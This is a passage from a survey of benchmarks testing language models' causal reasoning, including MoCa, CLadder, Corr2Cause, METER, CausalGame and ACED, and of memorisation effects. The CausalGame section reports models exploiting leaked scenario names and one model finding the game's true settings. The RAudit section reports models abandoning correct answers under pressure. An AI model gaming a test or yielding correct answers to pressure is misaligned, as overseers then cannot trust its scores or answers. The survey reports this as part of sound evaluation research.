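The researchers based the correct answers on their own intuitions or those of two philosophers, L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. They did not test any people. They also devised a definition of "cause" that gives the intended answer for every diagram, but they found it by trying definitions on these same diagrams. The scores therefore measure agreement with a few experts about cases that philosophers still dispute.

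Asking whether an event was necessary or sufficient leaves less room for dispute. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues assembled 58 such questions in 2023. They took 15 scenarios from earlier critiques of definitions of actual causation and wrote 14 new ones about a chemistry lab, because models might have memorised the originals. Each scenario has one question about a necessary cause and one about a sufficient cause.

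In one scenario, Alice and Bob both order Carol to shoot at the left window, and she does. Alice's orders override Bob's, and Carol would not have fired without an order. Alice's order was not necessary, because Bob's would have had the same result, but the original answer key had it marked as necessary. Kazemi and colleagues had three experts check all the questions, which led to changed answers for six. The story about Carol hardly changed, so a model that reasoned correctly would have lost a point under the original key.

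Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71% on the corrected questions, where guessing would give 50%. It made 11 errors on questions about sufficient causes and 6 on questions about necessary causes. It usually gave both definitions correctly but sometimes misread the story. In one scenario, watering protects flowers from hot weather, but the model assumed the flowers would probably die even if a neighbour watered them.

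### How norms change people's answers

People treat some necessary causes differently from others. In a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both contributed in the same way, but people mostly say that the professor caused the problem.

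The norm doesn't have to be a rule. People also tend to pick out events that are statistically unusual.

The effect depends on how the causes combine. When the outcome needs both events, people see the rule-breaker as more of a cause. In 2017 Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe found that people see the rule-breaker as less of a cause when either event is enough on its own.

They explained both results with one measure of causal strength. A reasoner imagines event A happening or not happening, in proportion to how normal it is. When the reasoner imagines A absent, the question is whether the outcome would disappear with everything else as it was. When the reasoner imagines A present, the question is whether the outcome would follow, with event B now also varying according to how normal it is. If a and b are the probabilities of imagining A and B, the strength of A is:

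Both events needed: (1 − a) × 1 + a × b

Either event sufficient: (1 − a) × 0 + a × 1 = a

Suppose that people imagine a permitted action 90% of the time and a forbidden one 10% of the time.

| | Rule-breaker | The other person | Each person, if neither breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events needed | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Either event sufficient | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the pen story, the professor's causal strength is 0.99 and the assistant's is 0.19. The professor's offence mainly makes the assistant seem less of a cause. If the boss had told Billy to stay away from the room with the motion detector, Billy's causal strength would be 0.10 instead of 0.90.

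### MoCa

To find out whether models respond to the same factors as people, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, collected 144 stories about causes from 20 published papers, and 62 moral dilemmas from four others. They gathered 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Experts also labelled each causal story by six factors:

- whether the outcome needed all the causes or just one
- whether the event was normal
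- whether the norm was a rule or a statistical regularity
- whether the person acted or failed to act
- whether the person knew what might happen
- whether the event came early or late

If between 40% and 60% of people said "yes", the researchers labelled the story ambiguous. Of the causal stories, 48 had the answer "yes", 50 had the answer "no" and 46 were ambiguous. The table shows how often each model chose the correct label out of the three. The last column is the probability that a model leaned more towards "yes" on a randomly chosen "yes" story than on a randomly chosen "no" story, where 0.50 is chance.

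| Causal stories | Agreement with people | Telling "yes" from "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 0.61 |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 41.3% | 0.67 |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | 37.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.4% | 0.51 |
| Always answering "no" | 34.7% | 0.50 |

Only the top two models clearly beat a program that always answers "no". The scores are not strictly comparable, because chat models such as GPT-4 had to name a label, while for older models the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On the moral dilemmas, GPT-4 agreed with people 41.9% of the time, but always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%.

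Some of the human labels would probably change with a different 25 people. If 65% of the population would answer "yes" to a story, its label would be ambiguous or "no" in more than a third of 25-person samples.

Nie and colleagues then measured each factor's effect as the average share of "yes" answers with the factor minus the average share without it. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. The effect was larger for text-davinci-003, but smaller models didn't show it. People, GPT-4 and Claude v1 gave more weight to broken rules than to statistically unusual events, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the opposite.

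These averages can hide the reversal that Icard and colleagues found. If breaking a rule makes someone seem more of a cause in some stories and less in others, a single average mixes the two effects. A model could match the human average without reversing its judgment. The original experiments often changed a few words in one story, but Nie and colleagues' averages also compare stories that differ in many other ways. A better test would compare only matched versions of the same story, separately for each way the causes combine.

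GPT-4 seems to read causal stories correctly even when it disagrees with people about the cause. Researchers asked it to explain ten of its "wrong" answers, and it got the facts right in all ten. The much smaller text-curie-001 got them wrong in eight of ten. After seeing a few examples, text-davinci-002 labelled the causal factors correctly 85.5% of the time, so it could often recognise a broken norm even though its causal judgments did not always match people's.

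### Predicting the majority

BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of difficult tasks, includes 187 similar questions about causes and intentions. The instructions, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reproduces, are to answer as "a typical person" would, so a model should give the majority's answer even if its own would differ.

The average person scored 69.6% on this test, and the best scored 100%. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the answer key treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote. If people split 70–30 on every story, the average person would score 70%, while a model that always predicted the majority would score 100%. The model would be better at predicting people's answers, but not necessarily at reasoning about causes.

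Six models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 62% and 69%. Zhang and colleagues then gave them a procedure based on the human findings. In this procedure, the model lists the events, decides which were necessary, sufficient or actual causes, and notes whether anyone broke a norm or acted intentionally. A fixed set of rules turns these judgments into an answer. GPT-4's score rose from 67% to 76%, and GPT-4o's from 62% to 74%. All of GPT-4o's improvement came from the questions about causes, since its score on the questions about intentions stayed at 85%.

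The researchers also built a larger test of 1,093 stories. GPT-4o wrote most of them by moving an existing story to a new setting. A model that always answered "yes" would score 53.8%.

| Larger test | Direct answer | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 67.2% |

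Four people who answered 100 of these questions averaged 65.75%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, so extra reasoning alone evidently did not help them predict the majority answer.

The improvements on this larger test are less convincing than those on the original questions. Zhang and colleagues reused the original majority answers instead of polling people about the new stories. They also checked that their own rules produced the expected answer for every rewritten story, which favors models that use those rules.

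Kazemi and colleagues adapted 142 of MoCa's causal stories and allowed "ambiguous" as an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 45%, where guessing would give 33%. It missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories but got about 65% of the others right. So in most of its errors, it failed to predict that people would disagree, which a model could do even if it reasoned correctly about the causes. When the researchers combined these stories with the 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.5%.

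Kazemi and colleagues also think that Gemini sometimes missed the role of norms. In their example, a computer deletes some spam emails when two people are logged in at once. Alice logs in when she is allowed to, but Zoe breaks the rules by logging in at the same time. Gemini said that Alice caused the deletion. The researchers say people tend to answer that she didn't, but the answer key they used agrees with Gemini, so the example doesn't support their point.

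A higher score on such tests may only mean that someone has told the model about the human findings. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) uses a prompt with the rule that ordinary people pick out abnormal, prohibited or deliberate actions as causes. The rule doesn't account for whether each event was sufficient by itself, so a model that followed it could go wrong in exactly the cases where the human effect reverses.

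### Causation or blame?

When people are asked whether someone caused an outcome, they may be judging whether that person is to blame. In a BIG-Bench Hard story that Zhang and colleagues use as an example, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets. Kate, who works in human resources, notices but does nothing, although she knows how to oil them. The machine breaks down. The majority answer is that Kate caused it to break. This is correct by the but-for test, but the same test would also count any other bystander who could have oiled the machine as a cause. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the answer is "yes" because Kate knew what she was doing, which sounds more like a reason to blame her than a reason to call her a cause.

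On one view, people first decide whom to blame and then adjust their causal judgment to fit. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe argue instead that norms affect which alternatives people imagine, and that this is useful because it directs attention to what someone should have done differently.

A story without people can help to separate these views. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) quotes one in which a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. In the original experiment, the black wire was supposed to touch the battery and the red wire was not. People picked the red wire as the cause. Since people don't blame wires, blame can't explain the whole effect, though it may strengthen the effect in stories about people.

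The majority answer is the right standard for testing whether a model can predict or imitate people, but a poor one for deciding whether it understands what happened. Naming both the professor and the assistant as causes of the pen shortage is not a causal error, because both were necessary for it. An engineer who wants to know everything that contributed to an accident might prefer that kind of answer.

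Researchers could ask separately whether an event was necessary, whether it was "the cause" and whether anyone was to blame. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people agreed on whether patients were responsible for harmful habits such as smoking, but models that answered without first reasoning held patients less responsible than people did for the resulting disease. A single question about responsibility could have missed this difference.

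### When models see the scene

A model can read in the stories which events happened and often how they are connected, but it has to infer this from a picture. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, showed physical scenes to GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and the smaller models Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2. They first asked simple questions about what was in the picture.

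In the easiest task, the models saw 100 photographs of towers of two to four coloured blocks and judged whether each was stable. GPT-4V and Claude could name the colours of the blocks, but they judged stability only slightly better than chance, and Claude's margin over chance could have been luck. The 107 people who took the same test were right 66% of the time.

Other pictures showed towers of 6 to 19 blocks, as in the game Jenga. The models had to predict how many red blocks would fall if someone removed a grey one. GPT-4V came close to human accuracy, even though the models struggled to count the blocks. The models also rated how responsible the grey block was for the tower's stability, from 0 to 100. Fuyu and Claude answered 100 for every picture, and Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2 always answered 50. Only GPT-4V's ratings varied, and they were weakly related to people's.

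The last task applied the but-for test directly. Eighteen drawings showed two balls colliding near a gate, with arrows for their paths. The models judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V answered 100 every time. Fuyu's ratings followed people's most closely, with a regression coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.85 between individual people and the group. But Fuyu also said the white background was pink in every drawing, so its score is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

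Most of the models could not reliably identify even the direction the balls were moving, which was the same in every drawing. Their wrong answers about causes may therefore come from misreading the picture. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues agree that poor vision explains part of the results.

Difficulty perceiving images may not explain all of the models' errors. When Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues described everyday physical and social situations in words, 147 people still generally did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) reports that more recent vision models do well on questions about what they see but much worse on questions about how objects affect each other. Most of them scored near chance on problems that involved changing the viewpoint or working out how light behaves.

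Physical scenes make it easier to choose a standard for judging models. A tower either stands or falls, so researchers can measure a model's accuracy separately from how closely it matches the judgments of people, who were wrong about roughly a third of the towers. There is no independently correct rating of a block's responsibility, but people's ratings are unlikely to reflect moral blame. Giving current models the same scenes both as pictures and as exact descriptions would show how many of their errors come from vision.

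## Tests whose answers can be computed

Some causal questions have a single correct answer because the problem states the causal graph and the probabilities needed to work it out. By contrast, people can reasonably disagree about whether a professor caused a pen shortage. A program can generate thousands of problems with computable answers and score a model's responses. However, most people could not solve them without training, so there is rarely a human baseline. Without one, the scores can't show whether models make the same errors as people.

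Models that reason before answering now solve more than 90% of the problems on some of these tests, but they do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what to compare.

### When observing and intervening give opposite answers

Suppose 200 patients have an illness, half of them severely. Severely ill patients are more likely to take a drug, and less likely to recover whether or not they take it. Severity is therefore a common cause of taking the drug and of not recovering.

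| Recovered | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe illness | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The recovery rate was 20 percentage points lower among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't. Yet the drug raises the rate by 10 points both among mildly ill patients and among severely ill ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because 80 of the 100 patients who took the drug were severely ill, compared with 20 of the 100 who didn't.

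To find the effect of giving everyone the drug, we take the recovery rate at each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is among all patients:

P(recovery | everyone takes the drug) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

P(recovery | nobody takes the drug) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Only a fifth of the people who took the drug were mildly ill, so the observed rate of 50% comes from the same sum with the wrong weights, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8.

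We need the causal graph as well as the table to decide whether to adjust for severity. Suppose instead that doctors had assigned the drug at random and measured severity a week later. The drug could then have made the illness worse, and adjusting for severity would hide that harm. The same numbers would mean that the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points.

### CLadder

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates problems like this one. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes its four parts, which would produce the drug problem as follows:

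1. The program chooses a causal graph, with arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to recovery and from the drug to recovery. Every variable has two values, and each has a probability given its causes.
2. It chooses a question, such as whether taking the drug increases the chance of recovery.
3. It calculates the answer. Since 0.65 is more than 0.55, the answer is "yes".
4. It turns the graph, the numbers and the question into English with a template.

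There are ten types of question, covering observation, intervention and counterfactuals. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the program to generate 9,866 new problems. The table shows accuracy on all the problems and on four of the ten types. "Reasoning" means the model reasoned at a medium setting before it answered.

| | All types | Average effect | Explaining away | Deterministic counterfactual | Collider bias |
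|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56% | 75% | 40% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 99% | 73% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 96% | 97% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 92% | 100% | 98% | 89% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 95% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 94% | 99% | 98% | 93% | 70% |
| Random forest | 87% | 97% | 92% | 49% | 100% |

The last row is a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, rather than a language model. Clarke and colleagues trained it on superficial features of the problems, such as their length, the first two probabilities and whether words like "increase" appear. It does not use causal graphs, yet it performed better than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning.

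It could do this because the program leaves patterns in its problems. In many questions about the average effect of an intervention, checking which of the first two probabilities is larger gives the answer. On the drug problem, this shortcut would fail if the overall recovery rates came first, but it would work if the rates for mildly ill patients did. The collider-bias questions are even easier to exploit, because the answer is always "no" when they ask whether one variable affects another and always "yes" when they ask whether it does *not*.

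Clarke and colleagues conclude that the strong models have most likely learned such patterns from CLadder problems in their training data. This is possible because CLadder has been public since 2023. When Clarke and colleagues trained four small and mid-sized models on 16,000 of the published problems, all four scored above 94% on the new problems. Newer tests such as Caliper and CausalFlip deal more directly with remembered patterns.

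But the results by question type don't fit this explanation well. A model that had learned the program's patterns should find the collider-bias questions trivial, but GPT-5.2 got only 59% of them right even with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the superficial features didn't help the random forest, GPT-5.5 scored 94% with reasoning and only 70% without it, as one would expect if it were working the answers out. A language model could still have found subtler patterns than the random forest did.

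Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph from the problems, and the accuracy of five models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They take this as evidence against causal reasoning, since a solver needs the graph to choose the calculation. But a reader can often guess the graph. For example, most people would assume that severity affects recovery even if the drug problem did not say so.

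When the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models' accuracy stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing. A person could also beat chance here by using common sense, because many of the stories follow everyday expectations. The result shows that the models can beat chance without calculating the answer, but they may still calculate it when they have all the numbers.

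Most worryingly, deleting a single word could make GPT-5.2 fail a question. It answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. These figures seem to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which got 75% of this type of question right. With reasoning it got 99% right, so it can't have been failing many of them in this way.

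### CounterBench

Models that had learned only CLadder's patterns should fail on similar problems from another source. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented events. In a simple one, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on until the last event causes Y, and the question is whether Y would occur without X. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

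Clarke and colleagues gave these questions to seven of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven scored between 48% and 53%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The researchers conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise.

However, their prompt asked for a one-word answer. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 53% with a plain prompt, but 76% when Chen and colleagues told it to extract the causal graph and work through the problem in steps. A method that also made the model check its conclusions and backtrack if necessary reached 90%. So a score near 50% on one-word answers doesn't show that a model can't solve the problems.

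This explanation works less well for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which could have worked through the steps before giving its one-word answer. It may have given the same answer to nearly every question, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types in the original study. The wording could encourage this. "X causes V1" does not rule out other causes of V1, so a model that allows for them has no reason to conclude that Y would not have occurred. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers would show whether this happened.

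CounterBench also has its own patterns. The random forest, which Clarke and colleagues had trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench, so a high score there would be no better proof of causal reasoning than a high score on CLadder.

### Corr2Cause

CLadder's questions include the causal graph. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test that gives the model a list of correlations instead. The model must work out what it can about the graph from these correlations, then judge whether a causal claim must be true.

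Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If there are no hidden variables and no two influences happen to cancel out, A and B must both directly cause C (a collider), so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. Under the same assumptions, if all three variables correlate but A and B are independent once C is known, C could be a common cause of A and B or the middle of a chain running in either direction. The claim is true in only one of these three graphs, so it is not valid.

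The problems have up to six variables, for which there are 5,984 different graphs. A standard procedure, the PC algorithm, avoids checking them all. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once other variables are known. Finally, it finds the colliders and works out which other arrows can point in only one direction.

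About 85% of the claims in the test are invalid, so a program that always answers "no" would be about 85% accurate. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, which gives an F1 score of 29.1. The always-"no" program scores 0.

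| | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 | 62.8% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 64.6 | 86.0% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 66.3 | 90.1% |
| o3-mini, in four separate steps | 83.8 | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 77.5 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, writing out the graph first | 86.5 | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 85.4 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, writing out the graph first | 88.6 | 96.5% |

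None of the 17 models in the 2023 study did much better than guessing. Jin and colleagues then trained several models on more than 200,000 examples. The best of these, a version of the small model RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. It had evidently learned more about the wording of the examples than about how to solve them.

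More recent models don't need this training, and rewording the claims or renaming the variables hardly affects them. In a single run, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original problems, 75.4 with reworded claims and 72.3 with renamed variables. The 2025 results come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), and the 2026 results come from *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026).

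Much of the remaining difficulty is keeping track of the graph. In one problem, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, mistakenly ruled out a link and gave the wrong answer. It answered correctly when it first had to list the links and arrows in a fixed format. To test whether the model used its list, Sun and colleagues hid the correlations and swapped in a graph that reversed the correct answer. The model's answer changed in 90% of cases. This is better evidence of reasoning over causal structure than accuracy alone, because a remembered answer would not have changed with the graph.

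But all the prompts from 2025 and 2026 explained the PC algorithm, and the original prompts did not. Some of the improvement since GPT-4 may come from these instructions. The later scores show that models can follow a long procedure for causal inference when the prompt explains it. Sun and colleagues did not test the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

### Three levels in one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares observation, intervention and counterfactuals using 4,145 short passages. Each passage comes with three multiple-choice questions: what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, and what would have happened if something had been different. Annotators checked the answers because no one can calculate them from prose. People also took the test.

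| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |

The models nearly matched people at finding causes but fell well behind on counterfactuals. This gap gives only limited support to the idea that each of Pearl's levels is harder than the last. The questions about causes mostly test reading, because the passage states or strongly implies the cause, and METER does not test statistical association, which is Pearl's first level.

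CLadder shows no such decline. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 94% of the correlation questions and 94% of the deterministic counterfactuals. This may be because CLadder states every causal link needed for a counterfactual, while METER's passages leave some to be inferred. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on METER's counterfactuals were answers that the passage did not support. Li and colleagues also looked for the source of these errors inside smaller models.

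How the passages were selected may have widened the gap between models and people. Li and colleagues kept only cause-and-effect pairs that three language models, including GPT-5, had labelled as unrelated when given the pair without the passage. This prevents models from answering from memory, but it also favours stories that contradict what models would predict. People may have found those stories less surprising.

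### Recognising that a calculation is needed

Solving the drug problem shows that a model can adjust for severity when given recovery rates for each level of severity. But a doctor might say only that 50% of patients recovered with the drug and 70% without it, and ask whether to stop prescribing it. A good answer would account for the possibility that sicker patients may have been more likely to take the drug. Even a perfect score on CLadder doesn't show that a model would consider this when the question doesn't mention severity.

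Some tests come closer to the doctor's question by hiding a statistical trap in a story. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) used 1,000 such stories. The traps included common causes, Simpson's paradox and collider bias, in which selecting cases by a shared effect makes unrelated causes look related. Chang and Geng tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. After a model answered, they pressed it to change its answer.

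Models abandoned correct answers 30.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% on arithmetic problems. The comparison isn't exact, because in the arithmetic test the misleading hint came before the model's answer. Still, a model that gives up a correct answer under pressure may not fully understand why the answer was correct. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jin Du and colleagues in which models' conclusions about statistical traps changed with the labels on the variables.

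### Experimenting on the survivors

In the blicket games, a model chose its own tests and saw every result. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' *CausalGame* (2026), it sees only some of the results. The model designs drones by deciding how well to protect each of seven parts, including the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits a final design, but it can inspect only the drones that return.

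In one trap, bad weather can destroy a drone's antenna, but a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose that 50 of 100 drones lose their antennas and 40 of those return, while only 20 of the other 50 do. If better protection saved every antenna, the survival rate would fall from 60% to 40%, even though protecting the antenna seems sensible when 40 of the 60 survivors have broken ones.

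Chen and colleagues tested 30 models on 14 versions of the game. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 52.0% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. When the models saw a balanced sample of drones instead of only survivors, the average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so missing evidence was a large part of the difficulty. A larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help GPT-5.5, which scored 66.8% at its ordinary setting and 65.4% at its highest.

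The models also had to explain their designs. On each of three criteria for causal reasoning, 87% to 92% of sessions scored zero. Other language models did the grading and agreed with each other only moderately, but the designs also suggest poor understanding. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best level of antenna protection, with a survival rate of 70%, and then raised it further for its final design.

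In early runs, the game's software accidentally revealed scenario names such as "deployment_zone_trap", so models could tell which trap they faced. In the runs where models noticed the name, their survival rate was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers removed it. This may be partly because the models chose better when they knew what to look for. But GLM-5.1 reached 94%, above the supposed maximum, so the leak must have helped in some other way too. At least one model had also found the game's true settings.

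### Deciding what to test

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) use newer models and separate two abilities more directly. In one part of ACED-Bench, their collection of tests, they tell the model what to find out, for example whether one variable affects another. The model can request observations or run experiments before it answers. The researchers tried different ways of organising the models' work, and with one of them, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the yes-or-no questions.

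In the other part, the output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped, and the model has to repair the system. It has about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and the model can run 15 experiments. The role of each control is random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal the answer. The model succeeds if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and can explain the cause well enough.

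| | Repaired the system and explained the cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below 4% |

Success on the yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to success at repairs, and vice versa. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the questions right but repaired almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but got only 62% of the questions right in the one arrangement for which Chen and colleagues list every model's score.

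The models failed at different points. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested a control that mattered and moved it in the helpful direction in almost 90% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 44%. The GPT-6 models usually failed because they missed a second control or the right setting. In some systems, the observed correlation points the wrong way, as it does in the drug problem. Opus found a working repair for these systems 38% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 56%. When a system had two independent causes, no model repaired it more than 6% of the time.

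Some of these failures have little to do with causal reasoning. After each experiment, the models received only the latest result and their own notes. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its success rate was 56%, up from 41% in its first run.

A working repair doesn't prove that a model understood the system. A short program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found working repairs for 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Across all the models, only 55% of working repairs came with a correct explanation of the cause.

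## How much of the success is remembered text

A model can answer a causal question correctly because the answer was in its training text. Binz and Schulz (2023) encountered this problem in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, where they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic psychology questions. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and the other six answers were all mistakes that people commonly make.

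The set included questions about causes. In one, about a blicket detector, GPT-3 correctly picked out the only object that could light the machine by itself. Others described pills A and B, which can each kill, and pills C and D, which can't. GPT-3 correctly answered questions such as whether a man who died after taking B and C could still have died without B.

Small changes to the problems misled GPT-3. When Binz and Schulz retold the pill story with machines that turn on or off, GPT-3 got some questions wrong and contradicted itself. In the puzzle about cards with vowels and even numbers, it chose the right cards when the prompt listed them as A, K, 4 and 7, but not as 4, 7, A and K. In another question, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green. When asked how likely it was that a black cab had caused an accident, GPT-3 answered 20%, even though the city had no black cabs.

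Some of these changes are more informative than others. In the usual version of one puzzle, a bat costs $1 more than a ball. Binz and Schulz changed it so that the bat costs $1 more than the bat, and GPT-3 still gave its usual wrong answer of 10 cents for the ball. A person reading quickly might assume a typo and give the same answer. GPT-3's error after the cards were reordered is harder to excuse, because their order has nothing to do with the answer.

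Binz and Schulz then generated new questions from Waldmann and Hagmayer's experiment on observing and intervening, with a story about substances in wine casks. When substance A caused both B and C, GPT-3 correctly predicted that C would be present more often when B was observed than when B was added. But it made the same predictions when B caused A and A caused C, even though observing B and adding it should then make C equally likely. Its predictions didn't depend on the causal structure, so its success in the first case was probably an accident.

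GPT-3 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, but the difficulty it exposed applies to them too. "Remembered text" can mean at least four things:

- the test item, meaning the question together with its answer
- the causal fact, such as that smoking causes lung cancer
- the published experiment, including the result that psychologists expect
- the question pattern, such as a form of wording whose answer is usually "no"

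A control for one kind of remembered text may not control for the others. For example, a question about smoking written after a model was trained can't be in its training text, but the fact it asks about certainly is.

### The test item

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which are 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, with measurements of both. Statisticians use the pairs to test whether a program can tell from the measurements which variable is the cause, but Kıcıman and colleagues gave the models only the variables' names. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a repeat of this test in which GPT-3 identified the cause in about 80% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 in about 89% and GPT-4 in about 96%.

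Kıcıman and colleagues also showed GPT-4 part of the collection's data table and asked for the rest. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it recovered 61%. GPT-4 had almost certainly seen the collection, then, but it may not have needed to remember it to answer correctly. For example, knowing that mountain air is cold is enough to say that altitude affects temperature. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show an ability to infer causes, especially when the model doesn't use the measurements. It adds that the collection's makers don't guarantee that every answer in it is correct.

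Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, designed similar recall tests for causal graphs. In one, they gave a model a graph's name and asked for its variables. In another, they gave it the name and the variables and asked for the arrows. They used six graphs that researchers have worked with for decades and four from recent studies. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 means a perfect answer.

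| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and variables |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Each of the four recent graphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column of scores is the better evidence of memorisation. A model can work out from general knowledge that smoking affects cancer, but it can't work out by reasoning alone exactly which variables the makers of a graph chose to include.

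### Why a failed recall test proves little

One result in the same study shows why the zeros are hard to interpret. The model listed the variables of the "Child" graph perfectly when given only the graph's name, but scored 0.06 when given half of the variables and asked for the others. A researcher who had run only the second test would have concluded that the model hadn't memorized the graph.

There is a similar doubt about the recent graphs. A method in which a language model builds up a graph step by step scored 0.54 on one of them, a graph about Alzheimer's disease. So language models must have some idea which arrows belong in that graph, despite a score of zero on the recall test. The wording of the request must also affect the score. Srivastava and colleagues say that low scores don't conclusively rule out memorisation.

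Suppose a recall test detects memorised text 30% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the chance that a model has memorised a text is 50% before the test, then after a failed test it is:

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

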